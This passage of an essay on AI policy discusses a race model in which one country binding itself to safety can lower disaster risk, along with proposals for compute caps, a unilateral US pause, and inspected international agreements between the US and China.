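The usual reply is that China would race ahead. Armstrong and colleagues don't examine a team that binds itself to complete safety, but in an example using their payoffs, a country can gain by doing so even if it regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. Suppose a law forces one of the two bitter rivals to take every precaution, and the other knows it. The other team can now win without taking large risks, so its best choice is to raise its safety from 50% to about 82%. The chance of disaster drops from 50% to 12%. The careful team wins only a third of the time, but its AI always works when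 it does, so its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

That result holds only if the rival understands the danger. A Chinese team that believed its AI was perfectly safe would see no reason to be careful, however far ahead it was. The result also reverses for an American who thinks a Chinese victory would be worse than a disaster that kills everyone. But it shows that a foreign competitor doesn't by itself make unilateral caution pointless.

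Lifland prefers laws that cap the computing power companies may use for AI research over laws that block a model unless its safeguards are good enough, because officials can't yet judge safeguards reliably. He still wants governments to be able to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

An international agreement could provide the most time. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, and the US lead over China is much shorter than that. Such an agreement would need inspectors. In the race model, extra information about capabilities makes things worse, but evidence that a rival is keeping its safety promises would remove the main reason for breaking one's own. This is why Amodei considers outside evaluators the key to checking any commitment on pace. The United States and China have so far taken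 steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

But negotiations are slow. If they took two years and AI kept improving at the rate METR measured, AI would handle tasks about a hundred times as long at the end as at the beginning. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause its AI research first and negotiate afterwards, partly to convince China that it is serious. If China were determined to race anyway, he would want the United States to resume work as slowly as it could without losing.
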